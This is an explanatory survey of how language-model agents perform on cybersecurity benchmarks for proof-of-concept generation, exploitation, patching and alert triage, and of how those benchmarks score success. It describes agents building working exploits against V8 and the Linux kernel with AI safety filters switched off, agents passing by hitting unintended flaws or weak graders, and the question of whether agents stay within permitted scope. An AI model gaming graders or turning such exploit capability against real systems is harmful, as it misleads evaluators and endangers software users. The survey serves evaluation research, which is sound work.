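# What language models can do on single cybersecurity tasks, and what separates that from an operational platform

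## The tasks, how they are scored, and what a platform would be

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping intruders out of software and networks and detecting those who get in. Much of it involves vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Since 2023, researchers have been testing large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, on parts of this work. Most of the tests cover one job at a time, such as reproducing a known flaw, repairing a piece of code, or deciding whether an alarm matters. An organisation defending itself needs all of these jobs done, in the right order, on systems that change from week to week. How relevant the scores on separate jobs are to this combined work depends on what the jobs are and what each test counts as a success.

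### The life of one flaw

Suppose a free software library for opening image files contains a mistake in how it handles lengths. Thousands of products include the library, and nobody has noticed the mistake in six years. The phases of dealing with such a flaw have fairly standard names. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, guidance from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists them as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

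In March a researcher discovers the mistake. It is a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. She only suspects the flaw from reading the code, so she makes a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw is real. Her PoC is a malformed image that crashes the library. To gain control of anything, she would need an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as the ability to run code on someone else's machine.

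She reports the flaw to the developers, who confirm it, rank it against everything else on their list, and write a patch, a change to the software that fixes it. *SoK*, a survey of language models in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), explains that the finder customarily gives the developers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public.

In June the developers release a corrected version and publish an advisory. The flaw also receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry holds an identifier, a brief description and any relevant references, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. The flaw is now a one-day vulnerability (also called an n-day), meaning that it is public, usually has a fix available, and is still open on every system that nobody has updated. Publication tends to raise the danger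 for those systems because attackers are more likely to develop exploits once a flaw is known, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) note in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST.

The developers cannot install the patch for their users. A hospital whose scanners run the library may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the new version first, or update other software that depends on the old one, and the delay can last months. Souppaya and Scarfone treat deploying a patch, verifying the installation and monitoring it afterwards as separate steps, because sending out a patch does not guarantee that it is in place.

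Meanwhile, somebody may have used the flaw, leaving traces in the hospital's logs. Detection software compares activity with rules or past behaviour and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Alert triage means deciding which to close and which to pass to an analyst. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review. An intruder who came in through the image library in April, before anyone had written a rule for this flaw, might have triggered no alert. Finding that intruder takes threat hunting, a search of the logs with no alert to start from.

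Security teams practise on cyber ranges rather than on live systems such as a working hospital's. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes a range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Ranges were built to train people and are now also used to test models on whole attacks.

### Turning a stage into a task

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Security tests mostly use an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. The software around the model is called the harness, and it supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) requires four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's limited working text, and at least one control that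 does not depend on the model following instructions. Programmers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark and grades the answers, which acts from outside the task rather than during it.

A published score measures the model and its harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a test of general programming.

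To build a benchmark, researchers isolate one stage of the life cycle and keep everything around it fixed. They put the software in a container, a sealed copy of a computing environment that behaves the same on every run. They write a prompt with the instructions, choose the tools, and limit the time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Finally, they add an oracle, an automatic check that determines whether an attempt counts as a success.

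What the agent is given at the start largely determines which stage the task represents. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 tasks drawn from past flaws in 188 open-source projects. In its main setting, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce a PoC. The task resembles discovery if the description is withheld. If the agent also receives the patch, the task resembles studying a one-day vulnerability. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), starts at a later stage, giving the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and two hours to turn it into a working exploit.

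*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a typical repair task, in which the agent gets the faulty code and a description of the bug, sometimes with a proof of concept or build instructions. For triage, Tsegai and colleagues give the agent a single alert and let it search four days of replayed logs. The simplest of their agents can make up to three tool calls before it has to escalate or dismiss the alert.

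### What a pass establishes

For PoC tasks, the usual oracle is a crash. The program runs with extra instrumentation that reports memory errors, and an input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. This test is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the two versions behave differently, and the fixed version often contains other repairs as well. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a task built on a flaw in one part of HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The agent's input crashed the program through a real defect in a different part, and it passed because the fixed version also repaired that defect.

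Ding and Wu looked for such cases in a complete run by the model GLM-5.3. Of 1,286 accepted inputs, they judged that 89 hit some other defect and that 10 left too little evidence to tell. Counting only hits on the intended flaw lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. The second figure is an estimate, because most of those judgements came from a language model reading the crash evidence and nobody has validated them independently. A correct input can also fail by crashing both versions. According to Ding and Wu's audit, the supposedly fixed version still contains some or all of the original flaw in 217 of the tasks.

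Even a flawless pass on a crash test shows only that the agent produced a PoC. To test for an exploit, Wang and colleagues place a freshly generated secret string, called a flag, where the agent has no legitimate way to read it. An agent that submits the right string has run code with privileges it should not have had. The researchers call capturing the flag necessary but not sufficient, since the agent might have exploited an easier flaw, so a second agent reads the full record of the attempt to judge whether it used the intended one. *CyberBinGym* (2026) scores the crash and the captured flag separately. That seems better than reporting a single "success" figure, which would not show which of the two an agent achieved.

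Scoring a patch requires several oracles, and Le and colleagues use four. A successful build shows that the code still compiles. Rerunning the PoC shows whether the known bad input still causes a crash. The project's existing tests show whether older functions still work. The fourth oracle is the developer's test, which the software's own developers wrote with their fix and which checks intended behaviour near the flaw. In the paper's example, the function `range()` in the PHP programming language crashed on a certain mixture of argument types. One patch corrects the faulty condition. Another rejects all mixed arguments, including combinations that PHP is meant to accept. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but only the first passes the developer's test.

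A repair score means little unless the reader knows which oracles were used to check the patches. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, at no more than $5 a task. It also warns that the agent may have memorised the published fixes, and that a patch which defeats the one supplied PoC can still leave the flaw open or break something else. The developer's test is stricter, but it reflects what one team intended, so a sound patch with a different design could fail it.

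In triage tasks, the oracle is a label, attack or benign, that is hidden from the agent, since there is no crash to look for. Tsegai and colleagues took their labels from annotated recordings of a staged attack. An alert counts as an attack if it matches an annotated event, and as benign otherwise. This scoring checks whether the agent's verdict agrees with the annotations, but not whether the agent had grounds for it. For example, an agent gets full credit for dismissing a harmless alert even if it looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

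### Counting the errors

Labels let us classify each verdict as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. The table gives these four counts for the simplest agent in Tsegai and colleagues' study, which ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agent's published recall and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) determine the counts.

| | Agent escalates | Agent dismisses | Total |
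|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 134 | 91 | 225 |
| Benign alerts | 1 | 1,021 | 1,022 |

Precision is the share of delivered alarms that are correct, here 134 out of 135, or 99.3%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system finds, here 134 out of 225, or 59.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 1 out of 1,022, or about 0.1%. An analyst who saw only the alerts this agent passed on would think it nearly perfect, even though it had dismissed four in ten attack alerts. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 92.6%, but an agent that dismissed everything would have scored 82% because most alerts are benign.

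Rates should also be reported with volumes. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company whose systems log 415,040 events a day. Fixed detection patterns caught 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day. That is about one for every ninety events, but still far more than a team of analysts can read. When Canale limited false alarms to 100 a day, the same patterns caught 1% of the attacks.

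Recall also depends on the unit counted. Canale measures it per attack, while Tsegai and colleagues measure it per alert. All 225 attack alerts in the Tsegai study come from one campaign, so an agent that dismisses 91 of them may still have given analysts enough to catch the intruder.

When systems search for flaws in real software, recall usually cannot be measured, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems by precision, the share of delivered findings, verdicts or patches that the maintainer or an independent reviewer accepts. A benchmark pass rate is the share of prepared tasks, each with a known flaw, that an agent completed. It does not measure how many false reports the agent would file on code without flaws.

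### What would count as a platform

A platform is a system that carries security work through every stage on real, changing systems, with known error rates, costs, and limits on what it may do.

"Platform" needs a testable definition because vendors apply the word to almost anything. A definition that includes any product with a dashboard would mean platforms have existed for decades. The requirements also have to be fixed, or sceptics could add a new one whenever a system met the old ones, and no system would ever qualify. Lbath and colleagues offer a usable model, a scale of autonomy based on the levels of driving automation, which defines each level by the work that remains for a human. At level A3, the system plans and runs a task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target alone. A system reaches a level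 only if most of the results it delivers are valid.

By that standard, the individual stages are less of an obstacle than they were. Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 agents had discovered, validated and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. But they rate each task separately, and they do not rate disclosure or deployment because neither has a comparable check of correctness. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers published up to March 2026 and concluded that the field had built agents able to act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They note that completing a task does not show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope along the way.

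When the stages are joined, errors in one can carry into the next. Single-stage tests exclude this problem by design, since they normally supply correct input. In a repair task, for example, the PoC provided triggers the flaw. In working use, an earlier stage produces the PoC and may get it wrong. If five stages each succeeded 90% of the time and failed independently, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

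*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests part of such a chain. In its easier setting, the agent receives a genuine PoC and the crash log, and only has to write the patch. In the harder setting, it receives the code and the means to build it, and must find a flaw, write a PoC for it and patch it. The oracle then checks that the agent's own PoC crashes the original program, that the patch stops that crash, and that the existing tests still pass. The benchmark does not cover reporting the flaw, releasing and installing the patch, or searching for anyone who exploited the flaw in the meantime.

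## Exploiting known vulnerabilities, with and without a description

An attacker who wants to use a one-day vulnerability can start from its CVE entry, which names the product, usually indicates the kind of mistake, and confirms that the vulnerability exists. Published tests differ in how much information they give the agent, from a full bug report and the source code to only the address of a running web application. This difference explains much of the spread in scores, but rarely all of it, because tests that withhold information also tend to use different software and different ways of judging success.

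### Fifteen flaws in 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested how often GPT-4 could exploit known flaws with and without a description. They collected 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 with CVE entries and one from an academic paper, and rebuilt each vulnerable program in an isolated environment. Their agent was 91 lines of code connecting a model to a browser, a terminal, web search and a few other tools. They gave it five attempts at each flaw and judged success by hand. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws with the CVE description and 7% without it. The nine other models they tried, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the description.

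Those percentages are 13 of 15 flaws and 1 of 15. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are 62% to 96% for the first and 1% to 30% for the second. The intervals are far apart, so the description clearly mattered to this agent on these flaws, but the size of the effect is much less certain than "87%" suggests. The intervals also assume that the 15 flaws are a random sample of a larger population, which they are not, because Fang and colleagues kept only flaws they could reproduce. The 87% is the success rate over five attempts, whereas a single run succeeded 40% of the time.

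Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but one of their follow-up measurements complicates this. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in 5 of 15 cases, yet it exploited only one of those five. Knowing roughly what was wrong was evidently not enough in the other four, so the descriptions seem to have helped by explaining how each flaw worked as well as where to look. They may also have helped the agent find public write-ups through its web search. Memory is a less likely explanation for its success, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that postdate GPT-4's training data.

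The study is out of date as a measure of capability, but its design is still useful because it tested the same agent twice on the same vulnerabilities, changing only whether the agent was given a description.

### Forty critical web flaws

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 and became public within about six weeks in May and June 2024. The agent receives the address of a running application and a list of eight outcomes that count as success, such as reading protected files, altering the database or logging in as the administrator. The "one-day" prompt adds the published description, and the "zero-day" prompt leaves it out. The term "zero-day" is used loosely here, because the flaws were already public when the researchers ran the test. Even without the description,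 the agent learns from the prompt that the application has a serious flaw and which kinds of damage to attempt.

The researchers ran three agents on GPT-4o, and their paper gives more than one top score. The results section gives 13% for the zero-day prompt and 25% for the one-day prompt, while the introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result over five attempts. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results over five attempts as 10% and 12.5%, which would be four and five flaws out of 40. By any of these figures, the agents failed on most tasks even with a description, and the description made far less difference than it had in 2024. One plausible reason is that a description helps little when the agent cannot carry out the attack anyway. Zhu and colleagues note that the published descriptions are often brief and high-level, so the agent still has to explore.

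AutoGPT, one of the three agents, did better over five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues found in its logs that it had sometimes come across an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. The oracle counted this as a success because it checks only for the eight outcomes, not how the agent reached them. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can exploit a *particular* flaw, though it is arguably closer to a real intrusion, since an intruder has no reason to prefer the harder flaw.

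The oracle had more serious problems. Fan and colleagues summarise a later audit, which found that one check searched the database logs for a certain command without confirming that the database had executed it. The audit estimated that this could overstate an agent's performance by 32.5%. In another task, the web application was supposed to contact an outside server, but an agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Reported success rates fell by 10% after the benchmark's developers fixed this. Fan and colleagues also found that the grader for the WordPress tasks could count changes WordPress made while starting up as the agent's work.

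These faults matter for the highest published score. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time with the zero-day prompt and no source code. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which predates the corrections. Fan and colleagues include the figure in their table but decline to compare it with results on the corrected version. Two other agents from early 2026, PenForge and AXE, each reached 30% over five attempts in their own set-ups. GPT-5.3-Codex was surely a much stronger attacker than GPT-4o, but its score under corrected grading is unknown.

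Finding flaws without a description is partly a problem of organisation. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single agent struggles to explore many possible flaws and to plan far ahead. Its system instead uses a planning agent to explore the target and decide which subagents to launch. On 14 real flaws, without descriptions, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent frameworks. This ratio needs care with so few cases, since a rise from one flaw to four would be nearly as large. The paper was published in March 2026 but circulated as a preprint in 2024, and a team of this kind was among the three agents that did so poorly on CVE-Bench.

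### From no hint to a full bug report

The CVE-Bench agents did not have the application's source code. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) supplied the code and varied the hints in finer steps. It recreated 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies or open-source projects had paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities) of $10 to $30,485.

Each flaw yields three tasks. In Detect, the agent has the code and the running system, and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, it also has the full bug report and the check that its exploit must satisfy. In Patch, it has the details of the flaw and must repair the code. Two more levels of information fall between Detect and Exploit. The first gives the agent only the general category of weakness, such as a missing authorisation check, and the second adds the title of the bug report.

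Each agent had up to three attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed, out of 40 of each type. "Custom" refers to a simple agent the researchers built.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 5 | 19 | 36 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 2 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 23 | 35 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 27 | 24 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 16 | 18 |
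| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Custom, o3-high | 0 | 15 | 14 |

All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the absolute numbers are old, but the contrast within each row is still informative. Codex CLI with o3-high repaired 36 flaws when given the details and found 5 without them. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 exploited 22 flaws from full reports but detected none.

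The Detect scores probably understate what the agents found. An exploit passes if it visibly damages the running system, or if it works on the current version and fails on at least one version in which the researchers have fixed a listed flaw. An agent that finds a real flaw outside the list may get no credit, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Even the smallest hint, the category of weakness, helped. With it, the rewards attached to completed Detect tasks, summed over all eight agents, rose from $9,700 to $18,705. (These sums count a reward again for each agent that earns it, so they are not the income of any one system.) Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard list has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker with no hint could run an agent once for each. That seems right, and it suggests that a larger budget could partly replace the hint. But the attacker would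 have to pay for hundreds of runs on categories that the target does not contain, and sort through whatever those runs reported.

The benchmark's apparently strongest results, Patch scores of up to 90%, depend on a fairly lenient test. The evaluator applies the patch, confirms that the system's functional checks still pass, and reruns one known exploit, which must now fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that faulty patches can pass. The score also depends heavily on the harness. With the same o3-high model, Codex CLI passed 36 Patch tasks, while the custom agent passed 14.

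### CyberGym, from 12% to 97%

No test in this area has a longer public record than *CyberGym*, which tests agents at four levels of information. At level 0, the agent gets only the unfixed code. Level 1, the main setting, adds a written description of the vulnerability, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds the trace of a real crash, which lists the functions that led to it, and level 3 adds the patch. Nearly all of the public record comes from level 1, which is the level the public leaderboard ranks. The description removes a great deal of searching, since the median project has 387,491 lines, but the agent still has to construct an input that reaches the faulty code and triggers the mistake.

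In the first version of the paper, the best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the general coding harness OpenHands, reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. The final version, published in 2026, puts the best results at about 20%. Scores then rose quickly. With one attempt per task on *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 51%, Opus 4.6 reached 67%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83% in April 2026, ten months after the benchmark's launch. In June OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offers only to verified defenders, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

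By then the leaderboard mixed two kinds of entry. Some came from model developers and tested a model in a fairly plain harness. Others came from security companies and researchers who had built elaborate systems around one or more models. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a company blog post, reproduces selected entries from August 2026:

| Entry | Builder | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESIR | TrendAI | System | 97.0% |
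| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | System | 93.2% |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | System | 91.2% |
| MDASH | Microsoft | System | 91.0% |
| Wiz Atlas | Wiz | System | 90.9% |
| DoGNAVY | DARKNAVY | System | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Model | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Model | 83.8% |

Entries on the *CyberGym* leaderboard don't all measure the same thing, because a task counts as solved if any listed attempt succeeds, and builders choose how many attempts to make. TrendAI reports spending about $6,000 on model fees across 60 rounds of developing its system. The system keeps what it learns from each solved task and reuses it on related tasks, including other flaws in the same project. A security team would want this feature, but it makes the system's 97% score a measure of how completely it covered a fixed, public set of tasks. The stored solutions would help less with a new flaw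 in an unfamiliar project.

TrendAI's system produced about 30% of its accepted inputs without a language model, using older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. TrendAI reasonably presents this as a lesson about choosing the right tool for each task. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because every flaw in CyberGym came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which had already found each one by fuzzing.

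A score of 97% is also hard to reconcile with Ding and Wu's audit, which found 217 tasks with an incomplete fix. TrendAI's system failed on about 47 of the 1,507 tasks, so it must have passed at least 170 of those 217. Some of its inputs may have triggered the part of the flaw that the developers repaired, and others may have triggered a different defect.

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that level 1 is now saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. The company saw failures that came from mismatches among descriptions, patches and expected crashes, and it suggests that the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security ability. depthfirst sells security software and has built a private evaluation that it plans to write about, so it has something to gain from CyberGym's retirement. On this point, though,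 the audit supports it. The rise from about 20% to above 80% is far too large for grading noise to explain. Differences of a few points at the top may mean very little.

All of these scores count crashes. Results for working exploits are much lower.

The CyberGym team also tested agents without a description, giving OpenHands the latest code of 431 projects and asking it to find new flaws. With GPT-4.1 it produced 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 zero-day vulnerabilities. With GPT-5 it produced 56 crashes and 22 confirmed zero-days, four of which GPT-4.1 had also found. The *CyberGym* site cites this as evidence that benchmark scores correlate with finding flaws in real software. Two models provide only weak support for a correlation, but the experiment shows that agents could already find some new flaws unaided in 2025, when the best level 1 scores were around 20%. Like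 other searches of real software, it doesn't measure what share of the existing flaws the agents found.

### Web applications without code or hints

Researchers can measure success without hints by building their own targets and keeping the list of flaws secret. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* does this with 100 private labs, each a small web application or interface with flaws based on the operator's own security research. The agent sees no source code and gets no hints. Each lab has four steps, from the first break to the end of an attack chain, and the agent must prove all four. On 25 November 2026, after a first attempt and a retry at each lab, Claude Opus 5 had solved the most labs, 22 of 100, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21 each.

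Partial progress was more common than these totals suggest. Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 steps, 88 of them in the 22 labs it solved and 90 in labs it did not finish. The first step alone may be a serious incident for an organisation that runs such an application.

BB Arena's ranking leaves out some leading models. It excludes any configuration that refused, on safety grounds, to continue in more than 10 labs, which removed 11 of the 31 it tested. None of the remaining 20 uses a Google model. The best score is therefore a lower limit on what models could do in late 2026. The operator also sells similar labs to companies that train AI for security work, and low scores on such labs help advertise them. This does not make the scores wrong, but no outside group can check private labs the way Ding and Wu checked CyberGym.

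GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% on CyberGym but solved only 12 of 100 labs on BB Arena. The missing description does not account for the whole gap, because the tasks differ in other ways. CyberGym's agent reads the source code of programs written mostly in C and C++, and it passes by causing one crash. BB Arena's agent probes a web application from outside and must complete a chain of four steps. Effort also varied between models, with GPT-5.6 Sol spending about 10 minutes on each lab and Claude Opus 5 spending 24. The newer GPT-6 Sol spent 6 minutes and solved only 5 labs, which seems to reflect giving up early more than a loss of ability.

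*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of an application's flaws a model finds. The researchers wrote five realistic web applications containing 118 flaws and tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had user accounts but no source code. They found 4 to 8% of the flaws using their ordinary abilities, such as running commands and sending web requests, and 10 to 19% when they also had a controllable browser and a professional web-testing tool. Refusals lowered some of the results, since GPT-5.4 declined to continue in two or three runs out of five.

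Those percentages are recall, the share of the 118 flaws that were found. A tester hired to check a company's application needs to find nearly all of its flaws, so 8% is a failure. An attacker may need only one, so such low recall is compatible with a successful break-in. Four to eight per cent of 118 is about five to nine flaws, or between one and two per application if they were evenly spread.

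Dahiya and colleagues work for SuperIntel, which develops specialised security models, and they argue for such models in their paper. They report that agents following a structured testing procedure, some of them running on the company's own model, detected more than 50% of the flaws within individual types ("per family"). This figure is not directly comparable with the 4 to 8%, which is a share of all 118 flaws. The benefit is also not specific to the company's model, since the researchers ran the same procedure with Claude and Gemini. It is plausible that a procedure helps, and this fits the results from teams of agents, but an independent group should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on the size of the benefit.

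The same paper contains the only test in this section that includes harmless code. Every task in the exploitation benchmarks above contains a flaw, so an agent that always assumes there is one is not penalized. Dahiya and colleagues also gave the models single functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them vulnerable, and asked whether each was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. In a program where 10 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, those rates would produce about 9 correct warnings and 427 false ones. The company's own defensive model had the lowest false-positive rate in the study, 9.7%, and would still produce 96 false warnings.

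## Complete exploits against hardened software

A crash alone gives an attacker fairly little. If a malformed web page crashes a browser tab, the user can reload the page. But a page that runs the attacker's code may let the attacker read whatever is open in that tab, and it gives them a foothold from which to attack the rest of the computer. CyberGym and similar tests require only a crash, while exploit benchmarks require proof of control, such as a captured flag.

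Developers of widely used software assume that some flaws will slip through, so they harden it with protections that make it difficult for an attacker to use a flaw to take control. One protection moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory each time it starts. Another is a sandbox, an isolated area that confines whatever goes wrong inside it. Some flaws that cause a crash can't be exploited at all, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones can.

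### ExploitGym: starting from a crash

ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg, which handles video. Another 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the working PoC, the source code and a description of the flaw, and it has a single two-hour attempt.

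Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13.4%, and GPT-5.4 solved 54, or 6.0%. None of the other four models reached 2%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that no exploit was possible, which partly explains their low scores. GPT-5.5's runs cost about $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed runs.

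Nobody knows the best possible score, because Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every task and some flaws may not permit one. All their runs together, including some with a six-hour limit, solved 239 tasks, or 27%. Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after the two-hour mark, so its 17.5% partly reflects the time limit.

The researchers ran these tests with two sets of defences switched off. One was the AI companies' filters, which stop a model from helping with attacks. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent made a tool call. The scores therefore show what the models could do without these filters, and an ordinary customer using ordinary prompts would have got much less help.

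The other set was the protections in the target software, which Wang and colleagues later switched on to rerun the tasks that each model had solved. Each cell in the table gives the count without protections, then the count with them.

| Model | User programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
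| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models, summed | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With protections on, Mythos Preview's successes amount to 5.0% of the benchmark and GPT-5.5's to 2.3%. The protections clearly matter, but the table probably exaggerates their effect somewhat because only the solved tasks were rerun. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail about half its reruns even against an unchanged target, and it had no second chance to get lucky on the tasks it failed.

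A task counts as solved only if the agent used the intended flaw. If every captured flag is counted instead, Mythos Preview gained control in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, which narrows the gap between them from 37 tasks to 16. In most of the extra cases, the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. As with CVE-Bench, the stricter count suits a defender judging one particular flaw, while the looser count is closer to a real intrusion.

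Language models judge which flaw an agent used, sometimes wrongly. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the humans every time, while the Claude Opus 4.6 judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted, too few to change the ranking.

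Later scores are much higher, but they are not directly comparable. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Neowin. The GPT-5.5 figure is nearly double what Wang and colleagues measured for the same model, perhaps because OpenAI allowed more time. By September OpenAI was using a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, in which the agent is offline and cannot install extra software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 42.4% for that model, 30.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

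In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports, from the company's figures, that it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.6 Cyber's score is lower than the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. A change in the test seems more likely than the newer model being worse at this task. Scores are therefore safer to compare within one announcement than across announcements. Within announcements, Astra scored 12 points higher than Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

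### ExploitBench: a ladder of stages

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so its scores do not show where failed attempts stopped. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures partial progress with 16 automatic checks in five stages. The agent must reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8's sandbox, get access to memory beyond the sandbox, and take over what the program executes. The last check requires the agent to run code of its choice.

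The benchmark covers 41 V8 vulnerabilities. The agent gets a short description and the patch, but no proof of concept, and V8's normal protections stay on. Each run lasts at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. The table shows, for a selection of the models, how many vulnerabilities each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs. All runs used the same plain harness.

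| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Access beyond sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
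| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

GPT-5.5 reached the second stage on 27 flaws, not far behind Mythos Preview's 37, but it produced no complete exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 18. A test that stopped at the second stage would have missed this larger gap. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own Codex harness, it produced one complete exploit. Most of the failed runs did not end near the 300-turn limit, so a higher limit alone would probably not have closed the gap.

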